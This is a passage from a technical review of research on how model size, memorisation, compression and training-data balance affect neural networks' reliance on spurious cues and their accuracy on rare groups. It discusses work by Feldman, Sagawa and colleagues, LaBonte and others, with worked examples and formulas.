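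They also measured interference by comparing two updates to the neurons most involved in the comparison task: the update from ordinary text and the update that would most improve the task. The cosine similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so ordinary text disturbed these neurons much less in the larger model. But a positive similarity means that ordinary text changed the neurons in a direction that helped the task on average, so this measurement alone doesn't show that the text was erasing what the model had learned. The better evidence of forgetting is that larger models kept more of their improvement between batches containing the task, and that spacing the same number of examples further apart made learning worse.

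Huang and colleagues don't claim that this fully explains why size helps. Larger models can also represent more functions and learn more from each example. The experiments did not cover models above 4 billion parameters, unusually long training, or extreme frequencies. The invented tasks also have nothing in common with the surrounding text, so a small model could not rely on a related skill, as it often could with a rare topic in real text. Huang and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants a model to learn a particular rare task may find it cheaper to add examples of that task than to train a larger model.

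### From rare tasks to exceptions

Losing a rare task differs from losing an exception to a rule. In the simplified network, tasks share no features, and the input always identifies the task. If a rare task doesn't fit, the network outputs zero for it, which is the average answer, rather than the frequent task's answer. Losing an exception is worse, because a network with no room for the difference between penguins and other birds will treat a penguin as a typical bird and predict that it flies.

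The utility rule can still be adapted to exceptions. Suppose 2% of the birds in the training data are penguins and all the others fly. A network that cannot tell penguins from other birds does best by giving every bird a flight score of 0.98, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. Learning to recognise penguins can reduce the error on flight by at most that amount. A network with one free unit would therefore not learn to recognise penguins if the unit could remove an error of 0.03 elsewhere. The low-rank network in the earlier penguin example dropped its third mode for the same reason.

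Applying the results on rare tasks to exceptions requires two assumptions. The first is that the exceptions share something a network could learn to recognise, as penguins do. If they share nothing, the network has to memorise each one. The second is that the network has no way to handle them with less capacity, such as reusing features it learned for another purpose. A network that has learned to recognise black-and-white swimming animals in order to predict what they eat could use the same features to correct its predictions about flight.

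### Why memorising rare cases can help

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model sometimes has to memorise single examples to do well on new ones. He treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, such as photographs of different bird species or from different viewpoints. In a long-tailed distribution, a few subgroups are common and many are rare, so a dataset will contain many subgroups that appear just once.

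Some training examples that are the only one of their kind are outliers that will hardly ever recur. Others come from subgroups with a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and together these subgroups make up a sizeable share of new cases. A learning algorithm that has seen only one example of each can't distinguish the outliers from the rare subgroups. If it doesn't memorise lone examples, it avoids storing the outliers but also gets the rare subgroups wrong.

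Feldman puts a price on this. The expected error of any learning algorithm is at least

$$\mathrm{Err} \ge \mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{opt}} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of lone examples it gets wrong})$$

where Err_opt is the lowest achievable error and

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

with α standing for the frequency of a subgroup. The chance that a subgroup appears exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. In other words, each lone example that the algorithm gets wrong costs it the share of future cases that are likely to resemble that example.

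Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. Each of these that the algorithm fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of examples. That is about five times the frequency of the rarest subgroup. An algorithm that fitted none of them would have an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

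The argument requires two conditions. First, the model must be unable to infer the lone example's label from the rest of the data, since otherwise it would not need to memorise the example. Second, what the model learns from the example must carry over to others in its subgroup, which Feldman calls coupling. Memorising one photograph of a penguin helps only if the model then does better on other penguins. A network that memorises the exceptions to a shortcut but keeps relying on the shortcut gets no such benefit, because it has stored only those exact examples.

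There is some evidence for coupling in image networks. In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman found pairs of unusual, visually similar images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the first sharply reduced accuracy on the second. Private training, which limits how much a model can depend on any one example, provides further evidence. Feldman cites results in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, with the same type of network. The examples that private training gets wrong tend to be unusual. Because the networks were the same size, this supports the importance of memorising rather than size itself, though private training also adds noise that could reduce accuracy in other ways.

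Later papers extend and qualify this argument. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that a model can combine memorised rare features to handle combinations it has never seen. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising does harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

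Feldman expected that limiting how much a model can memorise, for example by compressing it, would reduce accuracy most on rare subgroups. Developers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, so there is plenty of evidence on this.

### Compressing a trained model

There are three common ways to compress a model. Pruning removes parameters or whole layers. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Distillation trains a small "student" network to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher".

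In an early study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues trained a population of image networks at each level of pruning and recorded the label each population most often gave to an image. They called an image a pruning-identified exemplar if the pruned and unpruned populations disagreed on its label. Overall accuracy hardly changed with pruning, but the exemplars included a disproportionate number of unusual and noisy images, as Feldman's argument would predict. However, the definition counts any disagreement, even when the unpruned networks were wrong.

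Du and colleagues (2021) reported something similar for compressed versions of BERT, a 2018 language model. The compressed models did almost as well as the originals on ordinary test examples but noticeably worse on examples designed so that shortcuts fail.

More recent research on larger language models goes against this pattern. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 methods of pruning and quantisation to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They asked questions about entities of high, medium and low popularity, and divided each model's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before. On their main set of questions, the models kept a larger share of their accuracy on obscure entities than on famous ones. The difference was small after 4-bit quantisation but much larger after a form of pruning that removes a fixed fraction of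 every small group of weights. With that pruning, the retained share for obscure entities was 22.7 to 39.5 percentage points above the overall share, and the retained share for famous ones was 3.6 to 14.4 points below it.

The models were still more accurate on famous entities than on obscure ones. For example, if accuracy fell from 50% to 25% on famous entities and from 20% to 14% on obscure ones, the proportional loss would be larger for famous entities, but accuracy on them would still be higher. The order was also less consistent on a second set of questions. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that compression removes rare knowledge first.

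Compressed models may still answer some questions about obscure entities correctly because many of those answers were educated guesses. A model might correctly guess an unknown footballer's nationality from his surname, using a general pattern that may survive compression better than a specific memory. If so, the surviving answers would be generalisations that happened to work, and a footballer whose surname suggests the wrong nationality would be a better test, since most obscure facts are rare but not exceptions to a pattern.

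Wu and colleagues also tested whether compression makes models rely more on stereotypes, which are a kind of spurious correlation. In one test, the model has to decide which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations. If compressed models fell back on simple associations, their preference for stereotypical answers should have risen. After one form of 3-bit quantisation, it rose by about 6 percentage points in sentences about men but fell by about 4 in sentences about women. Removing 15% of the layers raised it by about 7 points for men and lowered it by about 9 for women. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation had similar effects on the probabilities for different social groups but increased the disparities between groups in generated text. Neither result shows that compression generally makes models rely more on stereotypes.

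### Compression changes more than capacity

These experiments are not a clean test of capacity, because compression does more than reduce it. In Wu and colleagues' results, three methods of quantising one model to 2 bits per parameter reduced its accuracy from 26.0% to 1.9% or less, while a fourth reduced it only to 12.3%. The nominal storage was the same for all four, so the difference must come from how each method rounded the parameters.

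A pruned network also differs from one that was small from the start. In Huang and colleagues' simplified setting, a narrow network trained to completion keeps the most useful features it has room for. Pruning a finished network removes the parts that the pruning method scores as unimportant, and without further training, the remaining parameters can't adjust to compensate. Some of the damage may therefore come from disrupting computations the network had learned, rather than from limited capacity.

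In *UniComp* (2026), a pruned model with 8 billion parameters retained 84% of its original score on multiple-choice tests of knowledge but only 40% on tests of reasoning. This suggests that pruning does more than reduce storage, which would be expected to harm stored facts most. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that pruning hurts memorised knowledge more than quantisation does, but it had models recall answers without any source to consult, which is probably harder for a pruned model than choosing from a list.

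Pruning could also be especially harmful to rare groups because of where a network stores information about them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identified the neurons with the largest gradients for each group of training examples and set their outputs to zero. Disabling as few as two neurons changed training accuracy on a minority group by up to 11.96%, with little effect on the majority. Those neurons were chosen deliberately, and ordinary pruning may or may not remove the same ones.

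Distillation adds a different complication because the student learns the teacher's mistakes as well as its knowledge. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students picked up the teacher's wrong answers disproportionately, and that random controls often matched the accuracy gains credited to distillation. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that distillation can increase reliance on shortcuts, and that the effects depend on the relative sizes of teacher and student. Isolating the effect of size therefore also requires a small network trained without a teacher.

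### A planted cue in a small network

Abbasi (2026) made this comparison in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, where the task is to identify which of 102 web services produced a stream of encrypted internet traffic. Abbasi added an artificial cue with eight values, which matched the correct service in a chosen share of the training examples and was random in the rest. About 13 services share each value, so the cue narrows down the answer but does not determine it.

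Abbasi then measured reliance on the cue directly, by comparing each network's score when the cue was right and when it was wrong. A larger drop means more reliance. The score is macro-F1, which averages performance over all the services and runs from 0 to 1.

| Training examples where the cue was set to match | Large network (2.3 million parameters) | Small network (101,000), ordinary training | Small network, distilled |
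|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

When the cue sometimes failed in training, the small networks relied on it almost twice as much as the large one. Distillation made little difference. When the cue never failed, the large network relied on it heavily too, so extra capacity helped only when the training data contained examples that contradicted the cue.

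Only the cue changes between the two scores, as in the test with the stars and moons, but the evidence has weaknesses. This effect of size was not among the ten hypotheses Abbasi registered in advance. The result comes from one dataset, three training runs per condition and two sizes of network. The two networks also differed in design, and the small one trained for twice as many passes through the data.

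The same experiments gave mixed results on overgeneralisation, in which a classifier confidently assigns traffic from an unfamiliar service to a familiar one. Abbasi tested this with unknown services from the same categories as known ones. On one measure of confidence, the small network trained without a teacher separated unknown from known traffic better than an ensemble of five large networks, scoring 0.846 against 0.805 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On another measure, the ensemble was slightly ahead, by 0.836 to 0.824. When Abbasi later analysed all the unknown services using the networks' internal representations instead of their outputs, the ensemble led by 0.073. The larger networks seem to have represented the difference between known and unknown traffic better than their outputs showed.

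### Using a weak model to detect shortcuts

Some methods of removing shortcuts assume that small models learn them most readily. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) trained a small and a large language model together, so that the small one would absorb the simple patterns, and then used only the large one to make predictions. Sanh and colleagues (2021) trained the small model first, froze it, and then trained a larger one alongside it. The usual way to combine two such models is to multiply their probabilities:

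$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{weak}}(y) \times p_{\text{main}}(y)$$

Suppose there are two possible answers and the main model is undecided. If the weak model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, their combined prediction does too. The error that drives learning is 0.05, so the main model learns little from this example. If the shortcut fails and the weak model gives the right answer a probability of 0.05, the error is 0.95, which is 19 times as large. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails, and nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand.

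Both methods improved accuracy on tests designed to expose shortcuts. This is evidence that small models rely on shortcuts and that their confident mistakes help locate those shortcuts. It doesn't show that large models avoid shortcuts under ordinary training. If they did, the small model would have nothing to correct. Small models also make mistakes on examples that are mislabelled or just difficult, so their errors are an imperfect guide to where the shortcuts are.

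*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) uses a partly trained version of the teacher network as a detector to identify the directions that shortcuts use. It then trains the student to follow the finished teacher and avoid those directions. The method had the best accuracy on ordinary images for 10 of 13 teacher–student pairs. The early version has as many parameters as the finished teacher, so it is a useful detector because of its lack of training, not its size. This agrees with the mathematics of Saxe and colleagues, in which a wide network first learns the same features that a narrow network keeps.

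Model size may still limit how well the correction works. Results from one of the pairs suggested that severely compressed students may need simple cues to tell images apart at all. If so, removing such cues would leave them without a better rule.

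## The case that spare capacity makes shortcuts easier to keep

Limited capacity can also stop a network from keeping a shortcut. Suppose a developer gives cows on beaches as much total weight in training as cows on grass. The rule "grass means cow" then produces a large loss. A network too small to memorise the beach photographs can reduce that loss only by finding a better rule, whereas a large network can memorise them and keep the shortcut.

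Sagawa and colleagues accept that a large network has room for the core feature. But they argue that it can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, and that training can arrive at one that uses the false cue.

### Counting what a network has to memorise

Their hypothesis is that training favours whichever perfect fit involves memorising the fewest examples.

Suppose a rule based on the animal's shape gets 200 of 1,000 training photographs wrong, because the shape is often hard to make out. A rule based on the background gets only 100 wrong, because 100 of the animals are in an unusual place. To reach zero training error, a network that uses shape has to memorise 200 photographs, and one that uses the background has to memorise 100. If training favours less memorising, the network ends up using the background.

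On new photographs, the shape rule would be wrong 20% of the time in every group. The background rule would always be right when the animal is in its usual place and always wrong otherwise.

Whether the network keeps the shortcut depends on how many examples contradict the cue and how noisy the core feature is. If 300 photographs had unusual backgrounds instead of 100, using shape would require less memorising than using the background. Size matters in this argument only because a network has to be large enough to memorise at all.

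### Weights as the cost of memorising

Sagawa and colleagues made the idea precise with a linear model. Each input has a core feature, a spurious feature and N random noise features that differ between examples. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. The model can therefore memorise an example by adding weight along its noise vector, which changes that example's score and hardly affects any other.

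If logistic regression without regularisation can separate the training data perfectly, its weights converge, apart from their overall scale, to the solution of

$$\min_{w}\ \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i$$

where y_i is the label, either 1 or −1. In other words, training finds the smallest weights that put every example on the correct side by a fixed margin. The importance that a developer assigns to each group doesn't appear in this problem, so reweighting has no effect on the final model.

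The 1,000 photographs illustrate what the smallest weights look like. We assume that each cue, shape or background, adds its weight to the score when it points to the right answer and subtracts it when it points to the wrong one. We also assume that each noise vector has a squared length of 100, so raising one photograph's score by q through its noise vector adds q²/100 to the squared length of the weights. A model with a weight of 1 on a single cue gives that cue's exceptions a score of −1. Raising each exception's score by 2, to reach 1, adds 4/100 to the squared length.

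- Using shape alone costs 1 + 200 × 0.04 = 9.
- Using the background alone costs 1 + 100 × 0.04 = 5.

Combining background and shape lowers the penalty further. If shape is equally unreliable against every background, the solution with the lowest penalty, about 3.5, puts a weight of 0.60 on the background and 0.28 on shape. The background outweighs shape whenever the two disagree, so the model misclassifies every new photograph of an animal in an unusual place, despite making no mistakes in training.

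A model with no noise features can't memorise anything. If it trains with the groups weighted equally, the background doesn't help predict the answer, so the model relies on shape and gets 20% wrong in every group. The larger model would do as well with 300 exceptions instead of 100. Its minimum-norm weights would then be 0.49 on shape and 0.26 on the background.

In the general version, Sagawa and colleagues compare the weights of models that use only one of the two features:

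$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, n_min is the number that contradict the cue, σ²_noise is the squared length of a noise vector, and the γs are constants. The bound on the left, for the smallest model that uses the spurious feature, grows only with the number of exceptions. The bound on the right grows with the size of the whole dataset, because a noisy core feature is misleading for a fixed fraction of all examples.

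They then prove that worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features, and that it can be below one quarter when there are none. The proof requires at least 99.95% of examples to follow the cue, but only about 95% do in Waterbirds. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it operates in ordinary datasets.

### Wider networks on CelebA and Waterbirds

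Sagawa and colleagues ran experiments in which every group counted equally in training. On CelebA, they trained a ResNet10 image network at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they kept a pre-trained network fixed, converted its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and trained only a classifier on top.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
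| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Overparameterised | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Overparameterised | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger ones. The overparameterised models correctly classified every training example in the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, but had their highest test error on those groups. Both tasks have two possible answers, so an error above 60% is worse than guessing. A rule that treats men as not blond would produce such an error on blond men.

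Sagawa and colleagues also made an artificial dataset whose groups differ only in the cue, since groups of photographs can differ in other ways. Of its 3,000 examples, 90% followed the cue, and the core feature was much noisier than the spurious one. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the data, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, an overparameterised model did best on the worst group. The harm from larger models also disappeared when the groups were the same size, or when the spurious feature was noisy enough relative to the core feature. These results closely match the counting argument.

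The evidence from photographs is less complete. The Waterbirds experiment changed only how a classifier used fixed features, so it gives little evidence about what a larger network would learn to represent. In the CelebA experiment, the smallest network did well on blond men partly by making more errors on everyone else. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 4.6% for the widest network under ordinary training.

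Strong regularisation separates the effect of parameter count from the effect of memorising the training data. When the penalty was large enough to keep training error above zero, the large reweighted models did much better on the worst group. On Waterbirds, larger models then seemed to do better than smaller ones, at least over the range tested. A small model still did best on CelebA and on the artificial data, so the penalty reduced the harm from larger size but did not always reverse it.

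### Why discarding data can help

Reweighting makes each exception count for more but leaves the number of exceptions unchanged. Subsampling instead balances the groups by randomly discarding examples from the larger ones until all are the same size.

In the example with 1,000 photographs, this would keep the 100 animals in unusual places and only 100 of the others. The background would then be wrong for half of the photographs, and shape would still be wrong for a fifth. A network would have to memorise 100 photographs to use the background but only 40 to use shape. The network with the smallest weights would give the background zero weight, and worst-group error would fall from 100% to 20%.

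Sagawa and colleagues found the same effect in practice. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all of them. Its average error, 11.1%, was about the same as the reweighted network's. With subsampling, increasing model size reduced both average and worst-group error on all three datasets.

Surprisingly, the model did better after losing more than 96% of its training data. The discarded images contain information about hair colour, but they also make the shortcut easier to rely on, and here the second effect was larger. Like reweighting, this form of subsampling requires developers to know the cue in every training example, and they often don't.

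### Ordinary training from scratch and after pre-training

Examples that contradict the spurious cue have little influence on ordinary training, so even a small network can rely on the cue. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their models this way, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every size. Making the networks larger couldn't raise the error much, because the small ones already relied on the cue.

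*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* examined ordinary training in much more detail, using several families of image networks and the language model BERT. It varied depth and width separately, and compared networks trained from scratch with networks first trained on a different, larger dataset (pre-training). For networks trained from scratch, worst-group error stayed roughly flat as size increased. Larger pre-trained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but no better or worse on CelebA. On Waterbirds, moving from a pre-trained ResNet with 18 layers to one with 152 reduced worst-group error by about 18%.

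These results limit the finding that larger models do worse under reweighting. A developer who doesn't know which cue is spurious can't reweight the groups to get a small, robust model, so choosing a larger model doesn't mean giving one up.

The argument about memorising also suggests why pre-training might matter. A network that already recognises birds well has a less noisy core feature. If a rule based on shape got only 50 of the 1,000 photographs wrong instead of 200, the smallest weights would be 0.60 on shape and 0.34 on the background. The network would then follow shape whenever the two disagreed, and worst-group error would be 5%. But the experiments measured only error rates, which also fall when a network gets better at recognising birds, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

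### Balancing the labels

Developers normally know each training example's label even when they don't know the cue. So they can balance the classes, such as by training on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, without recording anyone's gender. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that balancing the classes can change whether a larger model does better or worse.

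They took six sizes of the image network ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, all pre-trained and ranging from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, and fine-tuned them (continued their training on the new task). Besides the usual three datasets, they used CivilComments, where models must identify toxic online comments and the false cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. With a suitable method of balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as model size increased, and the trend was worst on CivilComments.

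The suitable method depends on which class the rare group belongs to. In CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Discarding non-blond people until the classes are equal keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from about 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the same procedure discards landbirds, including most of those on water, which are one of the two groups that contradict the cue. This lowered worst-group accuracy.

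Developers can instead show the model examples from the smaller class more often. On CelebA, each image of a blond person then appears 5.7 times as often as each image of anyone else. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose and then collapsed during long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments, ending no better than without this balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few examples of the rarest group, which the model sees repeatedly. We would expect this if memorising those examples removes the need for a better rule.

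The gains from size were as large as 40 percentage points among models that didn't fit all their training data, but at most 12 points among models that did. This also fits the argument about memorising, though less clearly than it seems to, because BERT never fitted all of MultiNLI at any size. Very small language models are also poor at judging whether one sentence follows from another, so much of the improvement may have come from getting better at the task in general. The type of network mattered too. LaBonte and colleagues found that balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy for ResNets of every size on CelebA, but larger networks still did no better than smaller ones.

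### Memorising without changing the size

A test of the mechanism should change how easily a model can memorise without changing its size. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* with a linear model that must tell two classes apart, which they compare to cows and camels. The core feature, which represents the animal, always identifies the class. The background matches the class in only 90% of training examples, but its signal is stronger, so the model learns it sooner. Each input can also contain its own random noise.

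Without the noise, the model starts by relying on the background. Once it gets the typical examples right, the exceptions account for most of the remaining loss, and the model shifts its weight to the animal. With the noise, the model memorises each exception by its noise. The loss reaches zero before this shift, so the model still follows the background on new examples. Bayat and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a large dataset and under certain conditions on the noise, the model follows the background on practically every new example.

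This extends the argument to cases where the core feature is perfectly reliable. Sagawa and colleagues' models rely on the false cue because the core feature is noisier. Here, the model relies on the false cue because it learns that cue first and then memorises the examples the cue doesn't fit.

Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much a network's confidence in each Waterbirds training image depended on having trained on that image. The dependence was greater for birds on the wrong background, which suggests that the network had memorised more of them. They then designed a training method that gives more influence to examples a model would otherwise have to memorise, which it identifies using predictions for images the model has not seen. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 47.2% under ordinary training to 90.5% with this method. On Waterbirds, memorisation fell as worst-group accuracy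 rose. It's hard to say how much of the gain came from reducing memorisation, because giving difficult examples more influence could help in other ways.

Memorising isn't always harmful, as Feldman's argument about rare subgroups shows. Bayat and colleagues give an example where a model learns the true pattern and memorises only the random errors in its training labels, with little effect on new cases. Memorising does harm when it replaces learning the pattern. The training loss is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

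### Large models behave as if regularised

Under ordinary training, a model can also learn a false cue without any exceptions to memorise. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure how much a model relies on such a cue by giving it a mismatched input, such as a truck on the background from a picture of a boat, and calculating how closely its output follows the boat picture's label. This tests the cue directly, as moving the stars and moons does.

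The analysis begins with linear regression in which the answer depends only on the core features, plus random noise. Without regularisation, and with enough data to determine the weights, the model learns no spurious correlation on average. A penalty on squared weights changes this, because the penalty is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated inputs than when it is all on one. Splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.5, and hardly changes the output if the inputs are nearly identical.

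For one core feature and one cue, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of α between them, their formula gives the cue a weight of

$$w_{\text{cue}} = \frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2}$$

where τ is the effective strength of the penalty. At a correlation of 0.8, this weight is 0 with no penalty, 0.14 at τ = 0.1 and 0.24 at τ = 1. The weight on the core feature meanwhile falls from 1 to 0.81 and then to 0.40. At very high penalties, both weights shrink towards zero.

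A developer who tuned the penalty for the lowest average error would still get a model that relies somewhat on the cue. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and certain conditions on the features, the penalty that minimises average error lies in the range where a larger penalty increases this reliance.

They then turn to large nonlinear models with p random features, where p grows faster than the number of training examples n. Such a model makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

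$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

where λ is the penalty the developer chose, 2d is the number of inputs, and μ̃²/μ₁² measures how far the model's activation function (the nonlinear step applied to each feature) is from a straight line. The first term remains even when λ is zero. A large model can therefore rely on a false cue as if it had a penalty, although the developer never set one. In simulations without an explicit penalty, a model with a common activation function relied on the cue, and one with an almost straight activation function hardly did.

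Wider models aren't always worse. The first term doesn't contain p, so once a model is large enough for the theorem to apply, adding features makes no difference if λ is zero. If λ is positive, adding features makes the total penalty smaller. More training data reduces the first term and therefore this source of reliance.

Regularisation appears to do harm here, although it helped in the experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds. The training objectives explain the difference. In those experiments the objective weighted the groups equally, so preventing the network from memorising exceptions forced it to find a rule that also worked for those exceptions. Here there is no reweighting, and the penalty is lower when the network shares weight between the core feature and the cue.

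### Simplicity bias

Spare capacity may also go unused. Ordinary training tends to find simple rules even when a network could represent more complex ones. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is a common explanation for why large networks generalise at all, but it can make them ignore useful features.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a boundary that uses it to separate the classes needs fewer straight pieces. To test whether networks favour simpler features, they paired images so that one class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car and the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Either image was enough to identify the class, but using both would have made the network more robust.

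The networks used only the digit in each image. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the digits among the test images, performance fell to chance. When they shuffled the photographs instead, performance barely changed. In other datasets, the networks relied only on the simplest feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Combining several networks did not solve the problem.

These cases are extreme, partly because of their clean design. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them. In an ordinary photograph, nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a cow.

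*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows mathematically how a simple cue can prevent a network from learning a more complex one. The correct answer depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input predicts it alone. The simple cue is a third input that matches the answer in all but a small share λ of the examples. Four neurons are enough to compute the correct rule, and the theorem covers networks from moderately wide to extremely wide.

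All of these networks learn the third input first. They soon classify the typical examples so confidently that those examples barely change the weights any further. The exceptions still produce a large error, but there are too few of them for the network to learn the correct rule as quickly as it would without the cue. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy on typical examples approaches 100% and accuracy on exceptions approaches 0%. The network sees new examples at every step, so memorising can't be the cause.

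The theorem requires λ to shrink as the number of inputs grows. Simulations with just ten neurons suggest that the network eventually learns the correct rule when exceptions remain reasonably common. Some neurons switch to that rule, while others continue to represent the cue.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with a single neuron, which starts with a strong cue and a weak signal of strength s. The time until the signal overtakes the cue is about

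$$T = \frac{\ln\left(\sqrt{\gamma}/s\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If s is 0.01, this comes to about 13 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. Making exceptions a hundred times rarer therefore makes the wait about 32 times as long. A developer who stopped early could conclude that the network was unable to learn the rule, when it only needed more time or more exceptions.

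### When size hurts, does nothing or helps

A larger model is likely to do worse than a smaller one on the worst group when three conditions hold: training gives extra weight to the exceptions, only the larger model can memorise them, and using the cue leaves fewer examples to memorise than using the core feature. Strong regularisation, or stopping before the model memorises the exceptions, weakens the effect.

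Size makes little difference when small models already rely on the cue, as they usually do after ordinary training from scratch, where exceptions are too rare to have much influence. Extra width also helps little when the cue is so much simpler than the core feature, and so rarely wrong, that the model barely starts to learn anything else.

Larger models tend to do better when the groups are balanced in number or the cue is noisier than the core feature, because either condition makes the shortcut less useful. Pre-training can have a similar effect if it gives the larger model a more reliable core feature to start from. Balancing the classes can also help developers who know the labels but not the cue, as long as it doesn't discard the rare examples that contradict the cue or repeat them until the model memorises them.

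## The case that training data decides and size does not

Whether a larger model does better on its worst group depends partly on properties of the training data, such as how often the cue fails and how noisy the core feature is. Some researchers conclude that the data matter far more than size. They argue that capacity limits which distinctions a model can make, but the data determine which of those distinctions improve its predictions in training, so a model of any size will follow a false cue if it helps predict the training examples.

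### An ideal learner that follows the false cue

A learner with unlimited capacity and unlimited data would learn every probability in its training distribution exactly. In a hypothetical task, such a learner classifies photographs as cows or camels, which are equally common. The animal's shape, the core cue, indicates the right answer 80% of the time because many of the photographs are blurred. The background, the spurious cue, is right 90% of the time. Within each class, the two cues are right or wrong independently of each other.

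| | Background right | Background wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 72% | 8% |
| Shape wrong | 18% | 2% |

When the two cues disagree, the odds favour the background by 9 to 4, so the ideal learner always gives the answer that the background suggests. Shape affects only its confidence, which is 97% when the cues agree and 69% when they don't. The learner is right 90% of the time in training and wrong about every photograph with a misleading background. A cruder learner that used only shape would be right 80% of the time on any background.

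The general rule is to add up the evidence from each cue as log-odds:

$$\text{score for cow} = \pm\ln\frac{p_{\text{core}}}{1-p_{\text{core}}} \pm \ln\frac{p_{\text{spur}}}{1-p_{\text{spur}}}$$

Here each p is the share of cases where that cue is right, and each sign is positive if the cue suggests a cow. The terms are 1.39 for shape and 2.20 for the background, so the background decides the answer when the two cues disagree. If shape were always right, its term would be infinite and the learner would ignore the background. The learner would also ignore the background if a developer collected new photographs where the background was right only half the time, because the background's term would be zero.

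The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, but size could still affect how reliable the core feature is. No network can recover a shape that a blurred photograph doesn't contain. But if the photographs were sharp and a small network was bad at recognising shapes, a larger one might get 95% of them right. The odds would then favour shape by 19 to 9 when it disagreed with the spurious cue. The example therefore shows only that capacity can't help when the core feature itself is less reliable than the spurious cue.

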